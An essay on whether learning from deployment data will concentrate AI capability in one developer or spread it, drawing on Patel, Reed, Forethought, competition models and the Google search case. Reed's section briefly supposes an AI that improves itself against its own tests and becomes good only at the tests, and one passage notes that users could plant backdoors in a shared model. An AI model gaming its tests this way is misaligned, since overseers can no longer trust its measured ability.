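# Does reliance on deployment data concentrate or disperse frontier AI capability?

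## The question and the two arguments

A company gives its bookkeeping to an AI agent, a program built on a general AI model that can open files, use software and carry out tasks with many steps. The agent records a delivery van as a running cost, when it should have recorded it as an asset and spread the cost over several years. An accountant corrects the entry. The correction is valuable because a system that learns from it will record the next van correctly, but it is not obvious who should have it. The model's developer could use it to train the next version, which would improve every customer's agent, including those of the company's competitors. The company could instead keep the correction and improve only its own agent. It is also possible for both to learn from it.

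A trace is the step-by-step record of what the agent did. Deployment data are the records of an AI system at work, including traces, people's requests and corrections, and the results of the work. Pooled learning is learning from one customer's use that improves the model for all customers. Private learning improves the system for that customer alone, and it does not have to go through the developer. The company could use its own ledgers to train an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and train further.

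One bookkeeping correction matters very little, but frontier developers, the companies that train general AI models at or near the highest current capability, see an enormous number of them. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) put the company's reach at more than one billion active users and more than two million businesses. If more use yields data that improves the product, and the better product draws still more use, the developer has a data flywheel. The most used developer might then pull away from the rest. But much of the data comes from other people's workplaces, and those people could charge for it, refuse to share it or use it themselves. So reliance on deployment data might concentrate AI capability in one or two companies, or disperse it.

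### Why the missing data might be work itself

Developers now teach models many specific skills before release through reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries a task many times and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. This happens in RL environments, which are practice tasks built with a way to score the attempts. The method works, but it needs a lot of data. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, wrote that each skill takes at least hundreds of human experts to write example answers and marking schemes. By his estimate, a person takes in about 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) before adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, a gap he puts at close to a millionfold.

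This waste hardly matters for common tasks, because the developer pays for the training once and sells the skill repeatedly. Patel counts accountants' everyday tasks among those that developers can train in advance. The waste matters more for tasks peculiar to one workplace. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes a dinner with a biologist whose work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher at the table replied that image classification was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel's point was that it would never be worth building a training pipeline for the way this lab prepares its slides, and then another for the next lab's next small task, when a person can just pick up each one. In the van example, likewise, the rule about assets is in every textbook, but perhaps three people in the finance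 department know that this company treats its Polish subsidiary's vans differently.

This is why there is interest in continual learning, in which a model updates itself from its work after release instead of only in separate training runs. Developers also have a commercial reason to want it. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, the research group Epoch AI expects most of the money in AI to come from automating ordinary work, and estimates that research and development spending drove only about a fifth of US labour productivity growth since 1988.

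### Reed's argument

Tom Reed went further in *The Goodhart Singularity* (May 2026), arguing that for most trades the data can come only from deployment. Many people in AI expect that once AI can do AI research unaided, it will quickly reach superhuman skill at everything else from inside a data centre. Reed disagrees, and his reasons bear on whether capability concentrates or disperses.

He starts by arguing that AI models are good at what they have practised and patchy elsewhere, so a model could outscore law graduates on the bar exam well before it could work as a lawyer. He doubts that training a model on one task with RL makes it much better at others. Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments, describes each one as a week's work by one engineer to fix one observed failure in a frontier model.

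Reed says that for most work, the internet holds descriptions, commentary and advice, but no record of the steps that got the work done. Code is the major exception, because the text of a program is the work itself. He compares training a model on writing about other trades to training a chess program on chess commentary instead of games. He asks how far AI coding would have got without the internet, and guesses that progress would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks most trades are in that position today. He gives the same answer to people who expect future models to need fewer examples, because better sample efficiency (how much a learner gets out of each example) doesn't help where there are no examples.

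Reed rejects the remaining option, simulation, for two reasons. The first is that an AI confined to a data centre could not tell whether it was improving at a trade it had never seen done. Even in software, he notes, human maintainers would reject almost half of the submissions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a standard test of code repair. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, so an AI that improved itself against its own tests might become excellent only at the tests. The essay's title comes from this argument. The second reason, which Reed thinks is more fundamental but also more speculative, draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek. He argues that people reveal what they want by choosing, so this information does not exist until a product goes on sale, and no simulator can produce it.

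These steps apply more strongly to some jobs than to others. The point about markets is strong for launching a product or winning an election, but weak for bookkeeping, where published standards settle most questions and a developer could generate any number of plausible ledgers to practise on. The developer could not generate the details about the Polish vans, however. For bookkeeping, then, Reed's argument probably makes deployment necessary only for the last part of the job, which is also the part least useful to other customers.

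### The case for dispersal

If Reed is right, firms with records of real work hold something that developers need and cannot make. He thinks these firms have far more power than they realise and ought to use it, as he says Ukraine is doing. He sees an opening for Europe, which has little chance of building the leading models but has a long history of science and industry, and the data from it. A company with only its own accounts to offer would not get far negotiating with developers, but a trade association might, or an accounting software maker with millions of corrections.

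Firms can also keep what they learn. Lorica (2026), in *What I learned from companies training their own models*, describes how Thomson Reuters starts from a strong open-weight model, continues its training on Thomson Reuters data and then refines it in several stages. The software company C3 AI had a more pressing reason to train its own model, because its in-house type system appears nowhere in public training data. A model that could only look things up passed 11 percent of C3's internal coding evaluation. Frontier models with agents and tools reached about 60 percent but took roughly two minutes per response. These figures are C3's account of its own tests, but they show the kind of knowledge that general models do not acquire by default.

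Models may also diverge as they learn from different work. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, published by the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026, Dwarkesh Patel counted fewer than five prominent AI "minds", all much alike because developers train them on roughly the same data. He expects them to grow apart as they learn from different jobs. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, argued on the podcast in November 2025 that companies would specialise. Once one company has put a lot of computing power and experience into becoming very good at litigation, he said, others would rather choose another field than start from scratch. Patel objected that one company could put a copy of its model into every job. Sutskever granted that this was a valid argument but did not answer it, saying only that his strong intuition was that things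 would go otherwise. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the podcast the same month that he too expects no single model to win in every field and region.

Reed also draws the opposite lesson from his argument. If the data comes only from doing the work, a developer may decide to do the work itself. It could enter one industry after another and run entire businesses in each. He imagines Anthropic building factories and hiring people to wear cameras and motion sensors on the job, and he points out that Anthropic already benefits from being its own customer for coding. Even if the company with the van refused every request for its corrections, the developer could still open a bookkeeping service. Vagle (2026), in *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition*, argues that a related danger needs a remedy: firms that depend on frontier AI may teach it enough to replace them. Reed does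 not choose between the two lessons, but he says that recreating parts of the economy would take time and a lot of money. The threat is therefore presumably most serious in trades like bookkeeping that need little besides software, and least serious in trades that need a chip plant.

### The case for concentration

In his first essay on the subject, written for the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2025, Patel compared working with a language model to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, sending her away at the first mistake and handing written notes to the next student. No one would learn to play this way, even as the notes got longer. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person does. He argued that such an AI would have an advantage over people because its copies could merge what they had learned. A developer with copies in thousands of workplaces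 would in effect have one AI learning every job at once. Patel thought this might amount to a superintelligence even without further advances in algorithms, and called it a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion".

He did not discuss in that essay who would own such a system. In August 2026 Patel predicted that returns to being ahead will accelerate, because the best model attracts the most use and the hardest work, gets the most instructive feedback and improves fastest. He added that caution could hurt a leader. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February and released it only in June, and under continual learning a company that waited that long would lose four months of experience. A rival with a slightly worse model could release it first and overtake the leader.

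Patel also expects customers to find it hard to leave. At present a programmer can begin a project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Anthropic's Claude Code. Once an AI has spent months learning how a company works, changing supplier will be like firing an experienced employee and training a new one, so the supplier can charge more. Companies will see this coming, so he thinks developers may subsidise customers who let the model train on their sessions, much as Google gives away search, and may withhold their best models from customers who refuse.

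Small firms may also have to use a shared model, even if they object to sharing. If what a model learns about one company requires changes to all of its weights (the numbers that training sets), the developer must run a separate version for that company, and a version runs efficiently only when it handles thousands of requests at once. Patel estimates that the best batch size for a model like DeepSeek V3 is more than 2,400 requests, and thinks that serving a single user alone might take a hundred or more times as much computing power as serving that user in a full batch. A large company can send enough requests to fill a batch, but a small one may not.

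Pooling is the weakest part of the argument. Patel concedes that merging thousands of separately updated versions back into one model may be harder than updating a single customer's version, and says only that someone will eventually solve the problem. He also asks how a developer would keep users from planting backdoors or malicious tendencies in the shared model. Incompetence would be a problem too, since many companies keep poor financial records.

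Eight months earlier, in his December essay, Patel had expected the reverse, with no runaway gains for the first developer to get continual learning to work. He argued that rivals would see how the feature behaved and copy it, that each further deployment would teach less than the one before, and that earlier supposed flywheels, such as chat use, had done very little to reduce competition. He did not return to these objections in August. He might have answered the one about copying, since a rival that copies a method of learning still lacks the months of experience, but the other two are matters of evidence.

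### Forethought's objection

Both arguments assume that an AI needs a great deal of experience to learn a job. The research organisation Forethought disputed this in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* in September 2026. It accepts that today's methods would need far too many examples to automate the whole economy. But it expects AI that has taken over AI research to find a much more efficient way of learning, and it cites humans as proof that one exists. It says that learning algorithms transfer well between tasks even though trained networks don't. For example, the AlphaZero algorithm could learn either chess or Go, although a network trained on chess is no use at Go. If a thousand people in each job recorded their screens and wore head cameras, within four months the developer would have about 300 years of experience to train a more efficient learner on. The AI would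 learn skills specific to one position by shadowing the person who holds it. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most work within a year of the burst of AI-driven research.

Reed had already replied to the general idea in July, in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. He imagined every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating the job. He suspects that a developer would need months of such recordings to begin, that the first attempt would fail, and that learning to use this new kind of data would take longer still, for a total delay of several years. Forethought also imagines recording workers with cameras, but the two sides disagree about how many rounds it would take. Forethought is unsure that training from scratch will ever match human learning efficiency, and relies on some mixture of better learning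 within a session, synthetic data and entirely new methods. Something new does seem necessary, because Patel calculates from published scaling laws that even an infinitely large model of the current type would cut the data it needs only about tenfold.

Forethought's recordings show people at work, not AI systems, so a developer could buy them without having any customers in the trade. If Forethought is right, the holders of data lose most of their leverage, because a developer that wants to record a thousand bookkeepers for four months can hire them. A firm would keep control only of data specific to it. Forethought expects many firms to make exclusive deals in which the developer trains a model on their data for their use alone, though the model would learn more slowly than it would from pooled data.

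The flywheel would also weaken, because a developer with a tenth of the leader's customers might have all the experience it needs. An AI that can learn how a company works in two weeks is easy to replace, which undercuts Patel's point about switching. Capability could still concentrate, but in whichever developer first had the efficient learning algorithm, largely regardless of how many customers it had. All of this assumes a learner that nobody has yet built. For models that learn as slowly as the ones Patel describes, the shared premise still holds and the dispute remains.

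### Three things that can concentrate, and two loops

Part of that dispute comes from conflating general model capability, skill in a particular trade, and profit, which can move in different directions. In Sutskever's picture, several companies have models of about equal general ability, but one is far ahead in litigation. Capability is then dispersed across the economy, though to a client who needs a lawyer the market looks a lot like a monopoly. Patel's lock-in doesn't require pooling. Private learning is enough to make a customer reluctant to leave, so several developers could each earn high margins from their own locked-in customers without any of them gaining on the others in capability.

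Forethought suggests that a developer could pay a firm more than its expected future profits for its data, perhaps in the developer's own shares, and still profit, because the resulting AI would be worth so much across the economy. A firm that bargains well can therefore get a share of the gains while still handing its skill to the developer. Data holders disperse capability only when they refuse to sell, sell on terms that keep what the AI learns from the data private, or sell to several developers at once.

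Use can also strengthen a developer without providing it with any data. In January 2026, *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, by OpenAI's finance chief Sarah Friar (2026), described a cycle in which computing power supports research, stronger models bring in users, users bring revenue, and revenue buys more computing power. That cycle does not include learning from use. Friar reported that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, and its annualised revenue from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. By July OpenAI was listing "real-world feedback" alongside revenue as a result of adoption. In August Friar (2026) wrote in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* that better products generate learning as well as demand, and that both flow back into the system.

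A popular developer usually benefits from both a data loop and a money loop, which makes it hard to tell from the outside which one explains its progress. Friar's figures cannot settle this, because revenue and computing power would rise together in either case. The two loops separate when a customer's contract forbids training on its data. If the company with the van signs such a contract and pays for a year of bookkeeping, the developer gets money for chips but no training data. A developer that pulled ahead because of customers like that would owe its lead to money, and giving customers more control over their data would not slow it down.

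## When an advantage in data grows and when it fades

Economists began modelling the data loop before there were commercial chatbots, mostly to study search engines. People who work on competition policy have long considered the loop powerful. *Layered Data Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026) recounts the view that dominant platforms use their control over data to lock customers in and expand into neighbouring markets, and that feedback from the data then entrenches them. Many executives hope to benefit in the same way, but the economist Andrei Hagiu thinks they are "usually wrong", according to Boston University's *When Data Can Give You a Competitive Edge—and When It Can’t*. The formal models help explain the disagreement, because changing one assumption is often enough to reverse the result.

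### Pooled learning, private learning and both together

Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, model competition between an incumbent and an entrant. In each period, both firms set a price, and all customers buy from the firm that offers the better deal. A product is worth a fixed amount to customers, plus an amount that rises with the number of periods in which the firm has made sales, usually up to a ceiling. The firms may differ in their initial product quality, how much data they start with, how fast they learn, and how high their ceiling is.

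With pooled learning, the firm that wins the first period wins all the others, and does so more easily each time. The winner is the firm that would create the most value if it served everyone from now on, with later periods discounted. An entrant that learns faster, or can go on learning for longer, can therefore beat an incumbent that has more data and has learned more from it so far, by selling below cost until it catches up. An AI developer with a better training method and patient investors would be in roughly this position.

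With private learning, the same firm wins under the same conditions but earns less. A customer who looks ahead knows that the rival's offer keeps the winner's price down, and that the rival can't learn this customer's business without getting the work, so the winner has to charge less now to compensate. On this account, Patel's lock-in would cost a far-sighted customer less than it seems to, because the lower initial price offsets part of the cost. Customers who don't look ahead pay as much as they would under pooled learning.

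AI agents would probably learn in both ways, and this combination helps the incumbent more than the separate results suggest. Suppose the company with the van prefers a newcomer's bookkeeping agent. If it switches alone, the new agent will come to know its books but won't learn from other companies' corrections. If it waits for others to switch first, the new agent has less time to learn its books. Each customer wants to choose the product the others will choose, so the incumbent can win with a worse product if everyone expects it to win. Hagiu and Wright derive this result for two firms that start from nothing and offer free products that customers can leave at any time. To overcome such expectations, a newcomer's product has to be better by about as much as the smaller of the two learning benefits, slightly discounted. This handicap disappears if either kind of learning is absent.

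### When one firm takes the market

Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021) reach a much starker result in *Competing with Big Data*. In their model, two firms take turns investing in quality, and customers divide between them according to the difference in quality. Raising quality by x costs a firm γx²/2 + αx(1 − D), where D is the firm's share of customers in the previous period. The constant γ measures how hard it is to innovate, and α measures how much user data matters. The second term shrinks as D grows, from αx for a firm that had no customers to zero for a firm that had them all.

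For almost any starting difference in quality between two firms, the market tips, meaning that one firm comes to dominate and the other never recovers. The range of starting positions from which both stay competitive shrinks exponentially as the firms' time horizon lengthens. Once the market has tipped, there is hardly any innovation, because the loser can't afford it and the winner can keep its data in reserve to use if the loser tries to return. Even an entrant with better technology may fail, because it needs more than half the market immediately after it enters unless its costs are much lower than the incumbent's.

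This result depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that quality has no upper limit, so the leader never has to wait while the follower catches up. The second is that each firm keeps its data to itself. Prüfer and Schottmüller show that if the firms share their user data, both face the same costs and the force that tipped the market disappears. Hagiu and Wright find that compulsory sharing helps customers when the firm receiving the data is far enough behind. It may not help otherwise, because an entrant that expects to receive the incumbent's data has less reason to offer low prices in the meantime.

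Neither model is likely to fit every job that AI might do. Bookkeeping can improve little once the books are correct, but it is harder to say where the quality of a legal argument or a product design would stop improving.

Prüfer and Schottmüller also describe a domino effect, in which data from one market makes innovation cheaper in another, so a firm that dominates the first can come to dominate the second. For a frontier developer, this would mean that records of coding work also improved its accounting agent. Reed doubts that practice at one task carries over to others that much. If he is right, a developer would have to win each market more or less separately.

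### Data that many firms can use at once

Data is nonrival, which means any number of companies can train on the same corrected ledger at once. Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, build a model of the whole economy on this property. Each sale produces one unit of data, and a firm's output is its labour multiplied by its data raised to a power η. More sales yield more data, which raises output and so yields more data again, and these rounds add up to a multiplier of 1/(1 − η).

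Jones and Tonetti use 0.06 as their central value for η, mainly because data probably accounts for no more than about 5 percent of the economy. At that value, the loop amplifies a gain by only about 6 percent. But the firms in their model are all alike, so none can pull ahead, and the small multiplier doesn't rule out a large shift of customers between two close competitors.

The model is more useful on the question of who sells data. A firm that sells its data helps rivals to displace it, so it may hoard data that would do more good if many firms had it. Consumers who owned the data would not face that risk, so they would sell it to everyone, subject to their privacy concerns. As Jones and Tonetti wrote in *Consumers should own their data*, Tesla's customers could sell their driving data to several carmakers, making it easier to enter the self-driving car market. The company with the van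 has mixed incentives, since competition among AI developers for its business does it no harm, but it may lose a good deal if its own competitors' agents learn from its corrections.

Whether such sales happen may matter more than who collected the data. Gans (2024) concludes in *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence* that lasting market power in AI depends largely on whether firms can trade data with one another. Hagiu (2024) adds in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage* that a challenger can buy data more easily than it can acquire users, and that public datasets and open models weaken the leader further. He makes an exception for data that is truly unique to one company, which he considers rare.

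Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, list data feedback among the forces that might concentrate the AI industry, along with economies of scale and scope, network effects and customer inertia. They thought data feedback was real, but that user data was not the main source of improvement in models. They worried more about the rising cost of training, since spending on computing power for frontier systems had roughly tripled each year, and about developers using their own best models to build the next ones, which requires no customers. They were writing in October 2024, though, and the record of a finished job with the client's corrections is probably more useful for training than a thumbs-up on a chat reply.

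### A model with two developers

A small model shows how these forces combine. It is an illustration, and the numbers in it are not estimates of any real market.

Developers A and B sell similar agents at the same price. A has a share s of all use, and total deployment data is 1, so A collects s and B collects 1 − s. A fraction φ of each developer's data reaches its rival by some route. Both can also buy the same additional amount of data, D. They therefore train on:

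n_A = s + φ(1 − s) + D

n_B = (1 − s) + φs + D

A developer's error rate is proportional to n^(−β), where n is the amount of data it has. If developer A has 70 percent of the data and developer B has 30 percent, with no leakage or purchases, A makes about 8 percent fewer errors than B when β is 0.1 and about 22 percent fewer when β is 0.3.

Some evidence supports this shape of curve. Jones and Tonetti fitted it to image-recognition studies from Google and Facebook and got five values of β between 0.033 and 0.143, averaging 0.082. At that average, doubling the data removes only about 6 percent of errors. The Google study went up to 300 million images and showed no sign of the curve flattening. Jones and Tonetti also cite values from 0.07 to 0.35 for tasks including translation and speech recognition, so a β of 0.3 is towards the high end. None of these studies measured what an agent learns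 from its own work.

Customers then respond to the difference in errors. If A's new share is s′, its odds are s′/(1 − s′), and the model sets:

ln[s′/(1 − s′)] = σ ln(B's error rate / A's error rate) = σβ ln(n_A/n_B)

The number σ measures how readily customers switch between developers. At σ = 5, a developer that makes 10 percent fewer errors gets about 63 percent of the market.

The remaining step is to ask what happens to a small lead. Let A's share be ½ + x. The two amounts of training data are then (1 + φ)/2 + D, plus (1 − φ)x for A and minus (1 − φ)x for B. For small x, the logarithm of their ratio is close to 4(1 − φ)x/(1 + φ + 2D), while the logarithm of A's new odds is close to 4x′, where x′ is its new lead. So x′ = gx, with:

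g = σβ(1 − φ)/(1 + φ + 2D)

This is the loop gain, the ratio of a lead after one turn of the flywheel to the lead before it. A small lead grows by itself if the gain is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. The table uses σ = 5 throughout and shows A's share after one turn, starting from 70 percent.

| β | Leakage φ | Bought data D | Loop gain g | A's share after one turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 60% |
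| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 78% |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.9 | 68% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 65% |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 60% |

With β = 0.3 and neither leakage nor purchases, A's share rises from 70 percent to 78, then 87, then 95. A leak of one fifth is enough to bring g down to 1, and so is bought data equal to a quarter of all deployment data. With a smaller leak, such as a tenth, g is about 1.2 and A's share still rises, but it stops at about 94 percent because B learns from a tenth of what A's customers do.

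At the average β that Jones and Tonetti found, the loop is weak. With σ = 5 and no leakage, g is 0.41. For a lead to grow, σ would have to exceed 12, meaning a 10 percent cut in errors would more than triple a developer's odds. Customers might be that sensitive if two agents cost the same and either could take over immediately, but they are less likely to be once an agent has learned their business.

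If half of each developer's customers refuse to let it train on their data, and there is no other source of data, g does not change, because both developers lose half their data and the ratio between them stays the same. Refusal weakens the loop only if more of the leader's customers refuse or if developers can buy data elsewhere. With D at 0.25, for instance, refusal by half of each developer's customers lowers g from 1.0 to 0.75.

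A gain below 1 still matters if A has some other advantage. Suppose A has more computing power, which adds the same small amount a to its lead every turn. The a added on the first turn produces a further ga on the next turn, then g²a, and so on, and the total approaches a/(1 − g). This is the same series as in Jones and Tonetti's multiplier. If computing power alone would give A 51 percent of the market, a loop with g = 0.5 raises that to 52 percent. With g = 0.9, as in the table's example of leakage, A ends up with about 59 percent. Near equal shares, this stronger loop multiplies the original advantage roughly tenfold, but the whole lead would eventually fade if A lost its advantage in computing power.

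### Diminishing returns and rare cases

Patel used AI consultants to illustrate his December 2025 objection about diminishing returns. The first thousand would each learn a lot on the job, but he doubted that consulting involved enough unusual situations for the millionth to see something very important that the other 999,999 had missed. He suspected that learning would follow a power law in the number of agents.

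However, returns that diminish as a power law do not let the follower catch up. The term n^(−β) already describes such returns, and they are compatible with a loop gain of 1.5. One more agent on top of a million makes no noticeable difference, but a developer with a million agents still has ten times as many as a rival with a hundred thousand. It makes half as many errors as the rival at β = 0.3, and about a fifth fewer at β = 0.1. For the follower to catch up without help, returns have to fall faster than that, as they would if both developers were approaching a minimum error rate that no amount of data could reduce. Korinek and Vipra cite a result by Gans that learning from data can even favour the firm that is behind, if returns fall quickly enough.

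Rare situations are the main reason to think the gains from more data won't level off. Patel wrote that workers do a hundred things a day that require judgment and context, and that these tasks vary from person to person and from day to day. If he is right, an AI consultant could keep meeting new problems for a very long time. A few of those problems might be worth far more than the rest. Jones and Tonetti mention research suggesting that rare results can have very high returns when search companies test changes to their products.

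But although rare situations can keep a lead from disappearing, they also limit its size, because each one is harder to find. Suppose the kth most common situation in a job occurs with a frequency proportional to k^(−a), where a is greater than 1, and that an agent fails only in situations missing from its developer's data. Its error rate then falls roughly as n^(−β), where n is the number of examples in that data and β = 1 − 1/a. For a = 1.5, β is about 0.33. For a = 1.1, where rare situations make up much more of the job, β is only about 0.09. In the second job, so much remains unseen by both developers that the leader's extra data removes only a small part of its errors.

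It also matters whether a rare case occurs at more than one company. An obscure tax rule that affects one company in ten thousand is worth learning once for everyone, while knowing about the Polish subsidiary's vans helps only the company that owns it. Jones and Tonetti describe a study of Amazon's sales forecasts in which more weeks of data on a product improved its forecast, but adding more products to the category hardly helped.

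Patel guessed that earlier flywheels had done so little to reduce competition because talent poaching, rumours or reverse engineering had cancelled out any lead. Prüfer and Schottmüller point out that hiring another firm's engineers brings over their methods but not the user data, so in the model this might remove an advantage in algorithms without raising φ. A rival that trained on the leader's outputs might gain some of what the leader had learned from its data.

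### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the two developers learn only from pooled data and that customers move freely between them. Private learning and switching costs would make customers slower to switch. That would lower σ for existing customers and weaken the loop, but it could also let a developer keep its customers, and charge them high prices, after its AI model had fallen behind. Developers would then compete for customers who had not yet chosen.

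The model also treats every unit of data as equally good. Hagiu distinguishes products such as web search, where use quickly and clearly reveals what people wanted, from activities such as credit scoring and venture investing, where the useful signals are slow or hard to read. An accountant may correct an agent within the hour, while nobody may ever find out whether a consultant's advice was right. If the best model also attracts the hardest and most instructive work, as Patel expects, the leader has better data as well as more of it, and the formula understates g.

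β is also not necessarily constant. According to *Is It AI or Data That Drives Market Power?* (Mihet, Gomes and Rishabh, 2025), better AI helps firms with a lot of data most, whereas access to already processed data lets firms with weaker AI compete. Hagiu and Wright's results suggest that the kind of improvement matters. If both firms get more value from each period of learning, the firm further along gets most of the gain. If both are already learning and now need fewer periods to reach the ceiling, the follower benefits because the leader is ahead for less time. Forethought's much more efficient learner seems like the second kind of improvement, but only if jobs have a ceiling and the follower gets the same algorithm.

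An advantage in data is also more likely to last if new companies cannot enter the market. Korinek and Vipra note that xAI, founded in March 2023 with no chatbot users, was among the top three on a popular leaderboard within 17 months. By September 2024, 14 companies had models that beat the original GPT-4. Entering the market this way takes a great deal of money, and it would be harder if new companies could get the data they lacked only from customers.

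These terms can be turned into questions about any product that learns from use: who collects the data, who is allowed to train on it, how quickly the returns fall, how much leaks to rivals, what rivals could buy instead, and who ended up ahead. If a company had most of the data and still lost, that is strong evidence against the flywheel in its market. A win is weaker evidence for the flywheel, since a company with most of the data probably had most of the money too.

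## Web search: what Google's lead in user data was worth

Google handles about 90 percent of the world's web searches and has long had more user data than any rival. Search is the best-measured case of a data flywheel because economists have separately estimated both halves of the loop: how much results improve with more data, and how many users a search engine gains or loses when its results get better or worse.

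### How a search engine learns from clicks

When a user types a query, the search engine looks it up in its index, a database of web pages, and ranks the pages it finds. If most people who type "train strike refund" skip the first link and click the third, the third link should probably move up. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) describes two uses for records of these clicks. The engine counts how often people clicked each link after a given query or similar ones, and it uses all the counts together to improve its ranking algorithm. The data costs almost nothing to collect, since users produce it by searching.

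A search engine needs only a modest number of clicks to find the best order of results for a popular query, and further clicks add little. A query that one person types each week gives the engine almost no click data. An engine with ten times as many users will receive that query roughly ten times as often, so a lead in users should matter most for rare queries.

Rare queries make up a large share of web searches. Klein and colleagues found that, in a week of searches by German users in April 2020, the rarest 95 percent of queries came up about once each on average but together accounted for 74 percent of all searches. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) found that about 39 percent of Bing searches over a year were for queries with fewer than 100 searches. The figures probably differ partly because a query that looks rare among a small group of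 users may be fairly common on a large search engine.

Google first challenged Yahoo, the leading search engine of the 1990s, with a better method. Yahoo had people sort websites into categories by hand, while Google's original algorithm, PageRank, ranked pages by the links between them and used no data about users. According to Klein and colleagues, Google began to learn from clicks only in 2001, and this made it the market leader by 2003. But Google first had to attract enough users to learn from, so the flywheel may explain how it kept its lead but not its initial rise.

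### The findings in *United States v. Google*

In August 2024 the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) describes the scale of Google's user data, reporting that Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices. Both figures came from the plaintiffs' economic expert, according to their filing *Google’s Contracts Harm Competition In The General Search Services Market*.

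Navboost, one of Google's ranking systems, learns from 13 months of queries and clicks by users worldwide. The court said this was equivalent to more than 17 years of Bing's data, in a passage reprinted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs*. Google was therefore collecting data about 16 times as fast as Bing.

These figures show how much more data Google had, but not how much the extra data improved its results. Google has long maintained that the returns to more data are modest. The court ruled that Google had broken the law through contracts that made it the default search engine in browsers and on phones, not by collecting data as such. Google was spending about $26 billion a year to secure those positions. Mehta (2025), the judge in the case, later restated the finding that the contracts kept rivals from accumulating the queries and data they needed to compete. On this account,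 Google's data loop depended partly on its money loop, because its payments brought in users and those users supplied data.

### Running a search engine on less data

Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich that promised its users privacy, ran an experiment for Klein and colleagues in April 2020. It varied the amount of click data while keeping its algorithm and index fixed. The researchers drew 5,000 queries, 1,000 from each of five bands of popularity, and Cliqz produced results for each query at twelve levels of data, from 100 percent down to 0.1 percent. To simulate 10 percent, it multiplied every click count by 0.1 and rounded down, so a link with ten past clicks kept one. More than 500 people then rated the top five results for 493 of the queries on a seven-point scale, along with results from Google and Bing, without knowing which engine had produced which results.

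For the most popular 5 percent of queries, quality rose until Cliqz used about a fifth of its data, then levelled off. For the other 95 percent, quality was much lower and was still rising when Cliqz used all its data. Raters liked Cliqz's results about as much as Google's on popular queries. On rare queries, Cliqz's results were far worse than on popular ones, while Google's were only slightly worse.

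The experiment within Cliqz isolates the effect of data, unlike the comparison between engines, where Google might also have a better algorithm for rare queries. Klein and colleagues consider their estimates conservative, since an engine that really had less data would also have trained a worse algorithm. However, rounding down could make rare queries look more dependent on data than they are. A link with a single past click disappears as soon as Cliqz gives up a tenth of its data, whereas an engine with a tenth fewer users would most likely still have recorded that click.

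The experiment could also only take data away, so it can't show how far Cliqz would have closed the gap with Google's logs. Cliqz announced soon afterwards that it was closing. A trial in China, which Klein and colleagues also describe, comes closer to measuring what a leader's data is worth to a smaller rival. A search engine there had been using the market leader's data to suggest searches to its users. When it stopped using that data for some of them, they clicked on its suggestions 4.6 percent less often.

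### What Google's data would do for Bing

A common measure of search quality is the click-through rate, the share of searches in which the user clicks the top result. Schäfer and Sapi (2023), in *Complementarities in learning from data*, used Yahoo search records to study how quality improves as more people search for the same thing. Allcott and colleagues read their results as showing that the click-through rate rose by 3 to 5 percentage points between a query's first search and its 5,000th.

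Schäfer and Sapi also found that Yahoo learned faster from its users as a group when it had more data on each of them. A company that knows its users well can therefore learn more from the same number of searches, so a count of queries may understate its advantage. But the study used ordinary records rather than an experiment, and queries that become popular may differ from those that don't.

Allcott and colleagues tried to deal with this problem using Bing's internal logs. They followed 43,991 queries for a year, choosing only queries that had no Bing searches in the year before. People who search for a news story on its first day may still be keener to click than those who look it up a month later, so the researchers counted only the changes in clicking that they could attribute to a change in the top result.

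They found that each doubling of the number of searches raised the click-through rate by roughly half a percentage point, adding up to about 6 points between one search and 5,000. They estimate that adding Google's data to Bing's own would raise Bing's average click-through rate from 23.5 percent to 24.8 percent, or one more click on the top result in every 77 searches.

Allcott and colleagues call this part of their work more speculative than the rest. They measured only new queries, few of which become very popular, and they assumed that data affects clicks only through the results Bing shows. Their results changed little when they allowed for learning from similar queries. The click-through rate is also a rough measure, since a user may find the answer on the results page without clicking.

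The estimate for Bing and the experiment at Cliqz both fit a curve of this shape, though they seem to conflict. If each doubling of the number of searches for a query improves its results by about the same amount, the first thousand searches help about as much as the next 999,000. Cliqz was near the bottom of the curve for most of its queries, while Bing, with about a tenth of the US desktop market and years of logs, was much further up. A lead in data could therefore keep a newcomer like Cliqz from offering good results while making little difference to an established second-placed company.

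### Defaults, habit and inattention

The flywheel also depends on whether better results bring in more users. Allcott and colleagues studied this in a field experiment with 2,354 American desktop users, 96 percent of whom mostly used Google. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded their searches, and the researchers randomly assigned them to a control group or one of three treatments.

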